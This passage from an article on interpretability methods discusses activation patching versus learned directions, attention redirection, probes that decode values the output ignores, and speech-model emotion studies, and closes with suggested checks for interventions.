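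A direction can be right even if patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole state. The name-position direction in GPT-2's residual stream also has a larger effect, and Makelov and colleagues had good independent evidence for it. The comparison also misses some misleading directions. In the toy network, patching the misleading direction and patching the whole state both give exactly 5. Whole-state patching shows how large an effect the network produces at a location, but not whether a direction corresponds to the right concept.

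### How a learned direction redirects attention

Much of the learned directions' excess over whole-state patching came from changes in attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches with all later attention weights frozen at their original values, which removed 58% of the total excess. Against a stricter reference that also allowed copying a second part of the sentence, attention accounted for 47% to 56% of the excess, depending on the model. Freezing attention reduced the effect of whole-state patching by only 10%.

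One example uses Qwen2.5-0.5B and a film review that says "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". Copying the whole layer-10 state at "cherished" from donor reviews with the opposite sentiment produced about 10% of the effect of replacing the entire review. Intervening on only the learned direction at that word produced 86%, which fell to 9% when attention was frozen. Almost all of the excess over copying the whole state therefore came from later positions attending differently.

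The same geometry explains how this can happen. Let $a$ be the gradient of a head's attention score with respect to the state at the attended position. Copying the whole state changes the score by $a \cdot \Delta$, while copying only along $d$ changes it by $(a \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$.

Suppose the states for the two inputs differ only in the first coordinate, with $\Delta = (4, 0)$, and the head's score depends only on the second, with $a = (0, 2)$. Copying the whole state from one input to the other leaves the score unchanged. Copying only along the direction halfway between the coordinates moves the state by $(2, 2)$ and raises the score by 4. If the head gives this position 2% of its attention on both real inputs, it gives it about 53% after this partial copy.

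This simplified account covers only the first layer after the patch and holds the other scores fixed. In the film review, the largest rise in attention came in a later layer, and no head's attention in that first layer changed by more than 0.02. A measure based on the formula was no better than simpler ones, such as the original attention weight, at predicting where attention would matter. The share of the learned direction's effect that was due to attention also depended on the task. Freezing attention removed 57% to 72% of the effect on tasks such as choosing between words like "ever" and "some", but only 16% to 26% on subject-verb agreement.

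The result weakens an argument on each side of the dispute. A supporter of the feature account might train a "danger" direction at the number, show that copying it produces a warning, and conclude that the network uses the concept of danger there. But the warning might appear because the patch made the colon attend to the number far more than it does for any real dose. A supporter of the attention account couldn't cite this extra attention as evidence either, because the patch created it. Only attention weights from unmodified runs, such as those in the weight-only swaps described earlier, show where the model attends without intervention.

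Directions computed by subtraction are less exposed to this problem, because they aren't optimized for a large effect. In the six small models, copying the value along the difference of means from one real run to another had about 88% of the whole state's total effect, while doing the same along a direction halfway between the difference of means and the average gradient had 211%. But steering can push a state further than any real input would, even along a direction found by subtraction.

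### A value that a probe can read but the output does not use

The opposite mistake is to find a concept in the activations and assume that the network uses it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested this on a task where they could write down the intermediate steps. They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. $D$ says which digit, counting from zero on the right:

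$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^{D}} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, dividing 255 by 16 and rounding down gives 15, and the remainder after division by 16 is also 15. The models gave the right answer for 99.83% of new combinations of number and base.

A natural guess is that the model computes $B^D$, then the quotient $N/B^D$, then the answer. Linear probes at the token for $D$ supported this guess, recovering $B^D$ almost perfectly and explaining 96% of the variation in the quotient. A linear model given $N$, $B$ and $D$ directly explained only about 50%, so the quotient isn't just a linear combination of the three inputs.

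Darade and Thorat then tested what information reaches the output positions from that token. They replaced its keys and values with those from a donor prompt that differed in only one of the three inputs. If the output positions used the quotient, changing any of the inputs should have affected the answer.

| What differed in the donor prompt | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
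| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions used only $D$ from this token, although the quotient could also be read from it. A search for the connections that mattered most found largely separate routes for $N$, $B$ and $D$, which met at the output positions. A network with only those connections still answered 93.4% of the test questions correctly.

Part of the explanation may be that some of this information is readable before the network is trained, since probes could recover the intermediate values fairly well even from networks with random initial weights. Darade and Thorat leave open whether the model computes the quotient elsewhere, perhaps at the output positions, which they didn't analyse. They found that a probe's success at one token was a poor guide to what information the rest of the network used from that token.

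The test is useful for minimal pairs because it varies each ingredient separately. A study that changed only $D$ would have found a strong probe and a patch that transferred the answer almost perfectly, and both results would have fitted the hypothesis that the output positions use the quotient. Only the results from donors with a different $N$ or $B$ showed that this hypothesis was false.

### The same speaker and the same words

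Peng and Nuched (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, found a similar gap in much larger models that take recorded speech as input. Five models had to say whether a speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. On two collections of acted speech, they answered correctly 47.4% of the time on average, while a linear probe on the state from which they produced the answer was correct 75.2% of the time.

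Part of this gap arose because the models favoured certain answer options regardless of the audio. Correcting for that preference raised accuracy by 1 to 14 percentage points. But much of the information lay in directions that don't directly affect the scores of the four options. A probe using only the best three such directions in an intermediate layer identified the emotions of new speakers with 48% to 95% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

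To test whether the models use this information, Peng and Nuchged paired recordings in which the same person says the same words with different emotions. They copied part of a model's state from its run on one recording into its run on the other. One patch used the four directions that feed the scores of the answer options. A second used four directions outside that set that a probe had found informative about emotion, and a third used four random directions.

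Copying the directions that feed the scores changed answers 2 to 36 percentage points more often than copying random directions, depending on the model and the collection. Copying informative directions that don't feed the scores changed answers at most about 2 points more often than copying random ones. It significantly increased the number of answers that switched to the donor's emotion in only one of ten conditions. The models therefore held information about the speaker's emotion that barely influenced their answers.

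The comparison favours the first set of directions because, by definition, the final layer turns those into scores. The small effect of the outside directions is informative even without the comparison. Peng and Nuchged caution that the models could use emotion in a nonlinear form or one spread over more than four directions. In Qwen2-Audio, the outside directions had as much influence as the first set at layer 20, but much less near the output. Even at layer 20, the change was usually too small to alter the answer.

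### Checks for an intervention

The first check is to copy the whole state at the same place and use the result as a reference. In the Tylenol prompts, copying everything at the colon in one layer from the 8000 mg run into the 1000 mg run might change the model's score for "yes, see a doctor" by 2. If copying only the value along the "afraid" vector changes the score by 0.5, that vector accounts for about a quarter of the colon's effect on the score, and the other directions account for the rest. If copying along a trained direction changes the score by 5, the extra 3 isn't evidence of a better representation. If copying the whole state doesn't change the score, changing it with a trained direction doesn't show that the network uses the colon at all.

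A whole-state effect near zero can be misleading, because the same information may also reach the answer through another position. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore recommend repeating the test with another part of the sentence copied as well, and using the larger effect as the reference. They also recommend freezing attention in every case. If the "afraid" value lost its effect when attention was frozen at the weights from the 1000 mg run, it would work by redirecting attention. The researcher would then have to check whether attention shifts in the same way in an unmodified run with 8000 mg.

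The other studies suggest further controls. Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual-recall experiment is a reason to train a direction on many pairs and test it on different ones. Makelov and colleagues advise searching for the direction in the residual stream, since everything a layer passes on at a position goes through it. They also advise confirming which components write to the direction and which respond to it. Changing an equal number of random directions, as in the speech study, shows how much any disturbance would change the answer.

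Researchers can test what the copied part contains by using donor prompts that change one detail at a time. For the Tylenol prompt, one donor could have a different dose of Tylenol, and another could have the same number of milligrams of a harmless substance. If the network uses a representation of danger at the colon, copying the "afraid" value from a prompt about a dangerous dose of another medicine should produce a warning, but copying it from "8000 mg of water" should not.
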